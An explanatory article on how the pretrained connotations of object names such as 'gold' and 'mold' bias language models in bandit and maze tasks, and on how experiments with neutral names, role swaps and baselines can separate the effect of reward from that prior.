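# How pretrained connotations of environment objects bias what reinforcement learning instills

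## What does it mean for a rewarded object to carry a meaning before training?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. For most of the method's history, the systems started with no prior knowledge. A program learning a video game could work out that coins were worth collecting only from its score. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have processed an enormous amount of human writing before any scoring begins. In that writing, gold is valuable, mold spoils food and keys open chests. When a developer then rewards a language model for reaching some object, the object's name already has associations that did not come from the reward, and these may affect what the model learns.

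Suppose a designer builds a small text maze. The model receives a description of the board, replies with a move such as "left", receives the new position, and continues until it steps on one of two tiles, "gold" or "mold". The designer decides which tile earns +1 and which earns −1. Rewarding mold instead of gold leaves the puzzle the same except that the two words are swapped, though it would look backwards to anyone who reads English.

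*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze of roughly this kind. Language models make fifteen moves in an 11-by-11 text maze with reward and punishment tiles worth +15 and -15 points. Some episodes include the warning "In 3 steps a strong wind will carry you to" either the reward or the punishment tile. The prompt also states what each tile is worth, which makes the results of such experiments harder to interpret than they look.

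### From pretraining to reward

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and pretraining adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The pretrained network can already play the maze to some extent, because choosing the next move is a form of predicting how a text continues.

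An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities for its possible actions. An agent with random weights acts almost aimlessly in its first maze, while a pretrained agent already favors some actions. A model's prior is what it tends to do or expect before a given round of reward training. A developer who applies reinforcement learning to a language model is therefore changing a policy that already has such tendencies.

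Much of this editing is based only on outcomes. The model attempts the same maze many times, and each attempt gets a single reward at the end. In Dr. GRPO, the variant Li and colleagues used, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then adjusts the weights to make moves from above-average attempts more likely and moves from below-average attempts less likely.

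Suppose six of eight attempts end on gold and two on mold. If the designer rewards gold, the average reward is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, so each gold attempt counts for +0.5 and each mold attempt for −1.5. If the designer rewards mold, the average is −0.5, so each gold attempt counts for −0.5 and each mold attempt for +1.5. The calculation is the same for both words, but the mix of attempts comes from the prior, and a lopsided mix can leave training with little information. If the designer rewards mold but only 2% of attempts end on it and the rest on gold, about 85% of groups of eight will contain no mold attempt. Every attempt in such a group gets a reward of −1, so every difference from the average is zero and the weights don't change.

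The prior enters through the words used to describe the maze to the model. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) explains this for the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks among a few options, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know. A classical algorithm works only with numbered arms and their past payoffs, so renaming the arms does not change its choices. A language model is given the problem in prose and replies in prose, which a small program converts into an action. The problem description has to name the arms, and the paper uses the term "semantic priors" for the tendencies that result when pretraining has tied those names to expected reward. The pretrained models it tested were shown rewards only in a prompt and received no reward training, but the words "gold" and "mold" would reach a model in training through text in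 the same way.

### Connotation and its measurement

In linguistics, a connotation is what a word suggests beyond its literal meaning. In *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, Allaway and McKeown (2020) describe connotations as "implied cultural and emotional associations". They divide the connotations of nouns and adjectives into six aspects, including social value, politeness, sentiment and associated emotions. "Snake", for example, is associated with disgust and fear. In their lexicon, 74% of 2,216 synonym pairs differed on at least one aspect. For a language model in a maze, the evaluative aspect is of most interest, so in that setting a connotation means the positive or negative associations that a word, emoji or object has for the model from pretraining.

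Such associations are measurable, and the best-known method predates chatbots. A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers, according to the words that occur around it in a large body of text. Words with similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of nearness. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, took 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words from an earlier psychology experiment. For each flower or insect *w* they compared its nearness to the two lists:

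*s*(*w*) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words

The effect size is the average *s* of the flowers minus the average *s* of the insects, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over all fifty names. It was 1.50, on a measure that cannot exceed 2 and where 0.8 is large by convention. The psychologists had found 1.35 from the reaction times of 32 people, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because theirs reflects variation among people and the embedding's reflects variation among words. The embedding had learned the association from text alone. The test did not include gold or mold, but "diamond" was on the pleasant list and "rotten" was on the unpleasant one.

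Modern language models don't keep one fixed vector per word, so the test had to be adapted. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) prompts a model with "These words are associated:", the word under test and "and". It then measures the probability of each pleasant or unpleasant word as the continuation, rescaled so that the probabilities over the lists sum to one. In three pretrained models (GPT-2, Mistral-7B and a version of Mistral-7B tuned to follow instructions), this method reproduced all ten human associations in a standard set, including the one for flowers and insects. Across 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness, the rank correlation between the human ratings and each model's scores was about 0.7. Human ratings are therefore a decent first guess at what a word connotes for a model, but they are unreliable for any particular word.

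Mohammad's *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025) contains such ratings for roughly 55,000 English terms. About 20,000 come from an earlier version, for which annotators compared terms with one another. For the 35,000 or so new terms, annotators chose among seven answers running from "very positive feelings" to "very negative feelings". Mohammad averaged about eight answers per new term and rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1. Scores from two random halves of these answers correlated at 0.99. The good–bad scale has a precedent in the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words between opposites such as heavy and light or strong and weak. Good–bad emerged as one of the three main dimensions of meaning.

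A lexicon gives each word a single score, whatever sense the word has in a particular text. This is a problem for "mold", which can mean a fungus or the hollow form into which a goldsmith pours metal. The second meaning is plausible when the word appears beside "gold", so a careful designer would measure the connotation inside the actual maze prompt.

Emoji can also serve as tiles, and they have sentiment scores too. For *Sentiment of Emojis*, Kralj Novak, Smailović and colleagues (2015) had 83 people label 1.6 million tweets as negative, neutral or positive. They scored each of 751 emoji as the share of its occurrences in positive tweets minus the share in negative ones. The mean was about +0.3, so a designer who picks emoji at random will tend to pick pleasant ones. A score near zero can mean that most tweets containing the emoji are neutral, as with the yin-yang symbol, or that it appears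 about equally often in happy and unhappy tweets, as with the crying face. A designer who wants a neutral tile therefore has to check the shares as well as the score.

### Good objects and useful objects

Pretraining also supplies knowledge of what things do. Knowing that a key opens a chest is a functional association, and it doesn't imply that keys are good or bad. The bandit experiments of Austin and colleagues used both evaluative and functional labels. Some arms had adjectives such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive", which express only approval or disgust. Others, in a farming version, had names such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", from which a reader can infer the likely harvest. The two kinds of label overlap slightly, since "productive" is positive as well as informative.

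An object's functional associations and its evaluative connotations predict different behavior. A model that fetches a key may be applying a fact about locks, and would presumably leave the key alone if the maze had nothing to unlock. But if a model heads for gold when gold earns no reward, it is showing an evaluative preference. Experiments with keys, doors and chests often test only the functional association, so applying their results to gold and mold requires further argument.

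### CoinRun and the wrong goal

The worry that an agent may learn a goal other than the rewarded one is older than reward-trained chatbots, and the classic demonstration involves no language. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play simple arcade games from pixels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the right end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

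They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent in a new situation stays competent but pursues something other than what the training reward was meant to teach. The reward contained no mistake, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical scores on every training level, so training on those scores could not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, because "go right" then sometimes failed.

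A maze game in the same work shows that an agent can become attached to a useful object without any influence from language. The agent earned points only for opening chests, which used up one key each, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, including ones it could never use, before opening the last chest.

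When several goals fit the training scores equally well, other factors determine which one the learner adopts. Langosco and colleagues point to ease of learning and to the learner's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. In a pretrained language model, the objects' connotations are an obvious candidate for such a bias.

### Amplification, overwriting and recruitment

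The simplest hypothesis is that reward amplifies a preference or behaviour the model had before training. Suppose the model already prefers gold. If the designer rewards gold, the model should learn quickly and end up favouring gold more strongly than it used to, perhaps in other games too. If the designer rewards mold, the model should learn slowly or fail, unless another existing habit, such as reading and obeying the scoring rule in the prompt, leads it to the mold tile. Training would then strengthen that obedience, and the model should favour gold again in a maze that states no rule.

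Overwriting means that training replaces the model's existing preference with one the reward favours. Rewarding gold cannot reveal overwriting, since the model already prefers gold. If rewarding mold overwrites that preference, the model should walk to the mold tile in a new maze that mentions no points, even when gold is nearer. The change could be limited to how the model behaves towards tiles, or it could extend to the word's associations. If the associations change, a test like that of Hodel and colleagues should show "mold" closer to the pleasant words than before.

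Under the recruitment hypothesis, training connects the object to a representation the model already had, such as one of success and failure. The model can come to represent stepping towards mold as success without mold itself becoming pleasant to it. Its internal activity as it approaches a rewarded mold tile should then resemble its activity during unrelated successes, and the same should hold for gold in a model trained on gold.

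Pretrained models seem to contain a direction in their activations that tracks something like value. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found such a direction in the language model Qwen3-8B, using examples with rewards in the prompt. It separates high from low stated confidence and correct from corrupted code. Steering the model towards the high end, by adding the direction to its activations, suppressed self-correction. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han and colleagues (2026) argue from reward-trained models that maze training uses a direction of this kind even when the tiles' connotations are close to neutral.

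Recruitment is the right description only if the policy comes to depend on the representation, and the representation's presence in the model does not establish that. Li and colleagues tested the dependence in Qwen3-4B by deleting a good-versus-bad direction at three layers. Before maze training, the deletion shrank the gap between the model's responses to good and bad announcements by about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. After reward training in a maze, it shrank the gap by 19%. This result comes from a single training run, but it is the kind of change recruitment predicts. The same experiments also give a reason not to take the label "success and failure" too literally. A direction fitted on episodes with advance warning lost most of its power to distinguish good outcomes from bad in episodes without warning, although the model had received the identical score report in both.

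The maze score reveals very little about which of these changes training made. If gold is always rewarded, an agent that reaches gold every time has a perfect record, whether training strengthened its liking for gold, strengthened its obedience to the scoring rule, or tied the gold tile to a sense of success. CoinRun has the same ambiguity, with positions in place of words. A perfect record in a maze that rewards mold rules out an agent that simply picks the nicer word, but it doesn't distinguish between the other possibilities. Learning speed doesn't settle the matter either, because a strong prior against mold makes early successes rare and so slows learning, whichever change eventually takes place. The changes can also happen together in one model. Telling them apart requires tests outside the training maze, with the scoring rule deleted or the tiles renamed, and counterbalancing, which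 means running the same training with each word in each reward role.

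## How far do object names steer a language model before any reward training?

A simple way to measure a model's prior is to have it choose among named options, score its choices, and see whether it follows the names or the scores. Several groups have run such experiments. With one exception, a fine-tuned puzzle solver, the models' weights did not change. Rewards and rules appeared only as text in a prompt, so anything the models learned from them was lost when the prompt ended. These results therefore describe models before reward training and cannot show what that training would instill.

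Developers had already tuned most of these models to follow instructions or to reason at length, so their tendencies may come from that tuning as well as from the pretraining text.

### Three options and four kinds of name

The most direct evidence comes from the bandit experiments of Austin and colleagues. A model picks one of three arms on each of ten turns. In the main condition, one arm always gives 75 points, another 50 and the third 25. The prompt shows how often the model has picked each arm and the arm's average reward, so the task requires no memory. But the prompt describes the rewards as random draws around an unknown average, so going by the prompt, one try of each arm might not be enough to identify the best one.

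The researchers gave the arms four kinds of name:

- random strings such as "f4tjo5", as a control
- sentiment words, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful"
- ranks, which read "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- world knowledge, meaning fields or clothes whose value a reader could guess

In the helpful arrangement, the arm with a reward of 75 had the best-sounding name. In the misleading arrangement, the best and worst arms swapped names. The task had three framings: a plain bandit problem, a farmer choosing fields, and a shop recommending clothes to a user in a warm or cold climate.

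The main measure is normalized regret:

normalized regret = (points lost compared with always picking the best arm) / (points lost by always picking the worst arm)

Over ten turns, the denominator is 10 × (75 − 25) = 500. Regret ranges from 0 for a model that always picks the best arm to 1 for one that always picks the worst. Trying each arm once and then staying with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points, a regret of 0.15. UCB1, a classical bandit algorithm, also scores 0.15.

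In the plain bandit framing, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 0.16 when the arms were named with random strings, a perfect 0.00 with helpful rank names, and 0.79 with misleading ones. With the helpful names, the model picked "Highest Reward" in all ten runs and never tried another arm, so the perfect score doesn't show skill. When that name belonged to the worst arm, the model tried 1.7 of the three arms on average and lost 395 of a possible 500 points.

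The table gives average regret for all three models, with the helpful arrangement first and the misleading one second. Random strings have only one arrangement.

| Model | Names | Bandit | Farm | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Random strings | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| | Sentiment | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| | Ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| | World knowledge | – | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
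| OLMo-3.1-32B | Random strings | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| | Sentiment | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| | Ranks | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| | World knowledge | – | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Random strings | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Sentiment | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Ranks | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| | World knowledge | – | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

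The rank names produce some of the largest effects, but they are poor evidence about connotation because "Highest Reward" is a statement about the payoff. In the misleading arrangement, a model that acts on that name is mostly following a false statement in its prompt. The sentiment words are more like gold and mold. In Qwen3-32B, swapping the sentiment words raised regret by 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the framing, while swapping the ranks raised it by 0.68 to 0.89. A pleasant word therefore has a real but fairly modest effect on this model.

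OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, by contrast explored little whatever the names were. With random strings in the clothing framing, it tried an average of 1.2 arms in ten turns, so it mostly stayed with its first pick. When it does this, a name that influences the first choice decides the whole run. With misleading sentiment words in the same framing, OLMo stayed with a single arm in every run, and its regret of 0.90 implies that this arm was the worst one in at least eight of the ten runs.

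Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google, was mostly unaffected. A model that tries every option once and settles on the best gets a regret of 0.15. The exception was the clothing framing with real garments, where Gemini's regret was 0.56 when the names were misleading. Austin and colleagues print the reasoning from one such run. The user lives in a cold climate, a flannel shirt has given a reward of 25, a midweight T-shirt has given 50, and the untried tank top would give 75. Gemini rejects the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. It then retests the flannel shirt, reasoning that the shirt suits the climate and its true average may be higher than 25. It is sensible to guess at the start that a tank top will disappoint a user in a cold climate, but retesting a shirt with two poor results while another garment remains untested is harder to defend.

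Gemini's resistance may be partly due to the set-up. The researchers limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) but did not limit Gemini's, so the table doesn't compare the models on equal terms. The task was also very small, with only three arms. With five arms, Gemini's regret with misleading ranks in the plain bandit framing rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the arms on average.

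These averages rest on ten replicates per condition, which the researchers call a major limitation. One run that goes the other way can move an average by as much as 0.1. Qwen's regret with misleading sentiment words in the plain bandit framing was 0.29 without noise in the payoffs, 0.54 with a little noise and 0.37 with more. This erratic pattern is probably due more to the small sample than to any effect of noise. The gap between helpful and misleading ranks in Qwen and OLMo is far too large to attribute to the small sample, but a gap of 0.15 for sentiment words might disappear in a larger experiment.

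### Negative scores and warnings

The effect of names depends heavily on whether the first result looks bad. In another condition, the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75, with the same gaps between them as before, so regret is comparable. With misleading ranks in the plain bandit framing, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 and OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28. With misleading sentiment words in the clothing framing, OLMo's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.34.

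Austin and colleagues attribute this to an expected scale. In ordinary text, a positive reward usually means that something went well. A model that picks "Highest Reward" and receives 25 points therefore keeps picking it, since it has no information that 75 was available. The model tries another arm if it receives −75, because a negative result looks like a failure.

To test the idea, the researchers forced the first choice onto the best-sounding arm, returned a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched on its next turn. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often when the reward was negative, but its size had no consistent effect. Gemini showed this pattern only in the clothing framing with real garments. The sign of the reward therefore matters in itself. This fits the expected-scale explanation, but the experiment can't show that the convention came from pretraining text.

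Warnings in the prompt helped, but not consistently. One version told the models that action names "may be misleading" and might not correlate with reward, and another added an instruction to explore. With misleading ranks in the plain bandit framing, the warning cut Qwen's regret from 0.79 to 0.47, and adding the instruction cut it to about 0.25. With misleading garments, Qwen's regret fell only from 0.86 to 0.79 with the warning and to 0.50 with both. In the farm framing with misleading field names, the warning alone raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45. In the clothing framing, the warning alone was enough to cut Gemini's regret from 0.56 to 0.18.

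The instruction to explore was the more reliable of the two sentences, but its success is weak evidence that the names had stopped influencing the models, because a model told to try everything will try even an option that seems unpromising. Both sentences also tended to lower scores when the names were helpful, because the models spent turns checking names that were right.

### A key that opens nothing

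Names such as "Arid Desert" influence a model through its knowledge of what things are good for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same sort of knowledge in an agent that moves through a maze with keys. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which sees the whole maze as a grid of symbols and chooses one step at a time. It is prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

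In one version, a locked door blocks the route, so the model has to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its steps were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. About 3% of its steps were wrong, and 75% of those went towards the key.

Another version offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. With no preference between the routes, it would do so in about 50%, provided nothing else about the mazes favoured the key's side. The researchers ran matching mazes without a key as a control, but they report only how much the paired paths overlapped (about 66% on average), not how often the model took the same route without the key. The model also reached the goal slightly less often with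 the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but that difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. But the prompt itself may explain why the model drifts towards the key. It told the model that keys unlock doors and, in a sentence flagged as important, to pick up the key before opening a door. The model received these instructions even when the maze had no door, and partly following them would lead it towards the key even without any association from games. Testing an object with an invented name under the same instructions would help separate the two explanations.

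The keys resemble those in the maze game of Langosco and colleagues, where an agent without language learned from the reward to value keys and hoarded ones it could not use. GPT-OSS-20B had no reward training in these mazes, so its weaker attraction to keys must come from the prompt or from its earlier training. If a developer trained it to open chests and later found it hoarding keys, the developer could not tell from the hoarding how much the reward had contributed.

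### A lever with a red arrow

In the bandit, a model can fall back on names because it doesn't know the payoffs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which the prompt gives the payoffs in full. In zero-shot coordination, agents from different developers have to act together without having met or communicated. In one game, two players have to choose the same lever. One lever gives a reward of 1.01, the highest available, and another is marked with a "big red arrow".

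The models played by writing a program that made their choices. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest reward, and the other models alternated between the two. When the researchers added a short text advising against arbitrary conventions, the models consistently chose the highest-reward lever.

Choosing the arrow can be sensible because the aim is to match a partner, and a conspicuous mark is a reasonable guess about what the partner will choose. The game is therefore weak evidence that markings override reward. It is better evidence that models treat a marking as a reason to choose an option even when they know all the payoffs.

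A name can affect a model's choices without sounding good or bad. In another game from Hayler and colleagues, one player sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and can either signal to a partner with a lamp or give up 5 points to remove the wall. When they replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light" without changing the payoffs, OpenAI's GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed it less often. Nobody could have predicted those shifts from how pleasant the words are. Choosing two tiles whose names have equal sentiment scores therefore doesn't ensure that a model treats them equally.

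### Safe lava and walls that move

Sometimes a prompt states that a familiar object now works differently. This happens constantly in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules are word blocks on the board. Walls are solid while the blocks WALL, IS and STOP stand in a row. If the player pushes one block out of line, walls become passable. Forming WALL IS YOU gives the player control of the walls.

In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the tendency of a model's learned associations to override a rule in its prompt "semantic inertia". They built 45 levels whose rules fit common sense, 45 whose rules contradict it (such as LAVA IS SAFE), and 50 that require the player to change the rules along the way. Each prompt lists the rules in force at the start.

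When two leading models of late 2025 had to answer with a list of moves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26 of the 45 ordinary levels and 6 of the 45 contradictory ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 28 and 6. Claude solved 8% of the levels with changing rules, and Gemini solved 10%. People who had watched a tutorial video did only slightly worse on the contradictory levels, solving 37 compared with 43 ordinary ones, and they solved 78% of the levels with changing rules. Harder puzzles may therefore explain some of the models' drop on the contradictory levels, but probably not most of it. The results on levels with changing rules are harder to interpret because those levels also require longer plans. Van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, likewise found that models of that year had difficulty reasoning about changing rules.

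A separate test didn't require the models to solve anything. Xu and colleagues took 45 situations in which the stated rule favours one move and common sense another, and measured how probable the model considered each:

Δ*P* = *P*(move that follows the rule) − *P*(move that follows the familiar association)

A negative value means the model favours the familiar association over the rule. In the Llama-3 family, the value fell from −0.10 in the smallest model to −0.18 in the largest. In Pythia, whose models are only pretrained, it fell from 0.16 to −0.11. In Qwen, it fell from 0.48 to 0.09, so even the largest model favoured the rule on average. The researchers conclude that larger models have stronger inertia. With only three sizes per family, these trends are suggestive at best. Very small models may also score well because they have learned too little about lava to have an association to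 overcome.

The result depended heavily on how the rule was written. When it was a line of code that assigned the property "You" to "Wall", the value was positive in every model and rose with size in all three families. For the largest Llama-3, the value went from −0.18 to +0.29. The same object can influence a model strongly in a prose description and weakly in a formal one, so the prior evidently depends partly on the format of the training environment.

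The researchers changed a model's weights only when testing their own remedy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 600 pairs of examples, each pair showing the same board under contradictory rules. The model learned to write a program describing the current rules, and an ordinary search algorithm then found the moves. This method solved 34 of the 45 contradictory levels, compared with 27 after standard fine-tuning. The model was trained on correct answers, without any reward. The result suggests that a model relies less on an object's usual meaning when that meaning is useless for predicting the answers in its training data. Counterbalancing is based on the same idea.

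### From untried options to reward training

These biases matter for training because reinforcement learning can score only what a model does. As in the earlier example of gold and mold, a reward that no attempt earns does not change the weights.

In the bandit experiments, OLMo picked the worst arm on every turn of all ten runs when given misleading ranks in the clothing framing. If those hundred choices had been training attempts, the model would have learned nothing, because each would have earned the same 25 points. By contrast, Qwen tried 2.8 of the three arms on average when given misleading sentiment words in the plain bandit framing, so training would have had better choices to reinforce.

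The comparison is rough and could err in either direction. A bandit player sees its earlier results and can adjust its choices. In a maze where each attempt ends at the first tile, the model starts every attempt with no record of the others, so its choices vary only by chance. That makes exploration harder than in the bandit. But training may involve thousands of attempts instead of ten, so the model will sometimes try even an option it rarely picks. How soon that option becomes common depends on how rare it is at the start.

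The benefit of negative scores may not carry over to reward training either, because it arose from models reading the scores in their prompts. A training program that subtracts the group's average reward makes the same update from payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 as from −25, −50 and −75, since the two sets differ by a constant. Making the score negative therefore won't lead the model to try other options unless the score also appears in the text it reads.

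Helpful names can also prevent learning. When Qwen picked "Highest Reward" every time, it earned 75 every time, so there were again no differences in reward to learn from. A developer training a model under those conditions would see a perfect record from the first attempt, even though training had changed nothing.

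## How can an experiment separate the effect of reward from the effect of the object's meaning?

An agent that walks to a rewarded gold tile may have favoured gold before training, so researchers need a comparison to tell whether the reward caused this behaviour. Different comparisons rule out different explanations.

### Objects with little meaning

The most obvious way to separate the two effects is to use objects with neutral connotations. *How's it going*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov's (2026) summary of their maze experiments with pretrained language models, describes a maze made of three emoji. A ruler earned a reward, a rolodex (a rotating card file) brought a punishment, and a receipt marked the ordinary path. The researchers picked emoji that do not differ in emotional associations, so if a trained model seeks out the ruler, a prior liking for rulers is unlikely to be the reason. But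 a model might still associate a ruler with exact measurement, and so with getting things right. An experiment with only neutral objects also can't show how reward changes a model's response to an object with a strong connotation.

Nonsense names remove more of the meaning. In their bandit experiments with prompted models, Austin and colleagues drew new random strings for every run and shuffled the order of the arms, so that no single string could drive the results. Training a model with rewards doesn't allow quite the same design, because if the rewarded tile has a new name in every attempt and nothing else marks it out, the model has nothing fixed to learn about. The name has to stay the same within a training run and change between runs. Random strings are also rarer than words, and a model usually splits them into more tokens, so slower learning with "f4tjo5" than with "gold" could come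 from these differences alone. Testing a bland but common word such as "table" would help separate their effect from that of meaning.

Some researchers instead create the prior themselves. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses small models with a known prior, such as the rule that a key opens a locked chest. It can therefore compare how readily a model abandons the key, before and after reward training, with how readily an ideal agent would. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) adjust the priors of pretrained models by fine-tuning one copy to produce a film quotation more often and another to produce it almost never. They then give both copies the same reward training. This varies the strength of the prior without the other differences between words like "gold" and "mold". But a habit of quoting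 a film, learned in a short round of fine-tuning, may not behave like a connotation learned from countless documents.

### Swapping the roles

In a role swap, the experimenter keeps the meaningful objects and trains two agents separately, rewarding gold and punishing mold for one and doing the reverse for the other. If each agent ends up at its own rewarded tile, the names alone can't explain the result. Han and colleagues call the swapped version of their emoji maze their most important control, and they still found their main effects in it.

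In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed how the objects in a game looked while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and pink enemies. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal. One version masked the objects with plain coloured blocks. Another reversed their meanings: enemies and spikes looked like coins and ice creams, ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies.

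| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Masked | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |

The reversed game took 4.3 minutes longer than the original, but that difference alone doesn't show whether misleading objects are worse than meaningless ones. With the masked game, the difference can be divided into 2.5 minutes for losing helpful cues and 1.8 minutes for gaining misleading ones. Comparing the masked game with the original also shows how players used the cues. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original, compared with 42 of 120 people in the masked game.

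Dubey and colleagues also tested whether changing a game's appearance makes it harder for a learner without prior associations. In a simpler game, new textures increased the time people needed from about one minute to two. A reinforcement learning agent that started with no prior knowledge took about 4 million actions with either set of textures. In a text maze, a small network trained from scratch could be a similar control, because it would have no prior associations with "gold" or "mold".

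However, the reversed game changed both what objects seemed to be for (a ladder that looks like fire) and how pleasant they seemed (an enemy that looks like ice cream), so the finishing times don't isolate the effect of connotation.

### A worked example of the missing baseline

The following numbers are invented. An untrained model picks gold in 60% of mazes and mold in the other 40%. After training, a copy rewarded for picking gold picks it 95% of the time, and a copy rewarded for picking mold picks gold 25% of the time.

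Suppose training raises the rate at which the first copy picks its rewarded tile from 60% to 95%, and the second copy's rate from 40% to 75%. Each copy improved by 35 points, and the 20-point gap between them was there before training. A researcher who had only the trained copies could wrongly conclude that reward works better when it agrees with the prior.

The same two trained copies could have resulted from very different changes during training. If the untrained model had picked gold 95% of the time, rewarding gold would have changed nothing and rewarding mold would have moved the model 70 points towards mold. If it had picked gold 55% of the time, the changes would have been 40 points towards gold and 30 towards mold. Amplification is a change from a starting point, so comparing the trained copies with each other can't reveal it. The researcher also has to run the untrained model in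 the same mazes, with the same prompt.

Even with the baseline, the answer depends on the scale. A common alternative to percentage points is the log-odds:

log-odds of gold = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of mazes in which the model picks gold. The value is zero when *p* is 50%, positive above that and negative below.

| Invented model | Picks gold | Change in points | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
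|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | – | +0.41 | – |
| Gold rewarded | 95% | +35 | +2.94 | +2.54 |
| Mold rewarded | 25% | −35 | −1.10 | −1.50 |

Training moved the model equally far in both directions when measured in percentage points, but much further with the prior than against it when measured in log-odds. The choice of scale can even reverse the conclusion. If the baseline were 65%, the model would move 30 points with the prior and 40 against it, but 2.33 with the prior and 1.72 against it in log-odds. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the data could therefore report whichever conclusion looked better.

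Economists have a related problem when they compare changes in two groups after a policy affects one of them. They assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which can be true of wages in dollars but false of their logarithms. Roth and Sant'Anna prove that this assumption holds on every scale only under restrictive conditions, and they advise researchers to justify the scale they use (*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, 2020). The exception is single yes-or-no outcomes, where a new scale only relabels the two values, but this doesn't cover log-odds, which transform a whole group's rate.

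Percentage points show how often behaviour will differ in practice, but a model that starts at 60% gold can rise by only 40 points, while it can fall by 60. Log-odds have no such limit and are closer to what training adjusts. Suppose a very simple learner has log-odds as its only adjustable number and follows the slope of its expected reward. Each update changes the log-odds in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of picking the rewarded object. This product is 0.24 whether *p* is 60% or 40%, so the first step is equally large in both directions. If this learner trained on mold for as long as it needs to get from 60% to 95% gold, it would end up picking mold about 94% of the time. The invented model reached only 75%, so its prior seems to have slowed its learning by more than gold's head start explains. This benchmark is rough because a real network has far more adjustable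 numbers, but a researcher can calculate it before training begins.

### Many pairs, and a lesson from rats

Gold and mold differ in more than pleasantness. For example, one word may be more common in the model's pretraining data. Repeating the swap with the same two words makes the estimate for that pair more precise but doesn't show whether it holds for other words. Full counterbalancing therefore uses many pairs, with every object in both roles. Some pairs should differ strongly in connotation and others hardly at all, so researchers can check whether the effect grows with the difference.

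The number of pairs then limits the strength of the statistical evidence, however many mazes each agent runs. If the prior makes no difference, each pair is equally likely to differ in either direction. Three pairs would all agree by chance one time in four, and eight pairs one time in 128. The probability that all pairs agree by chance falls below the conventional 5% only with six or more pairs.

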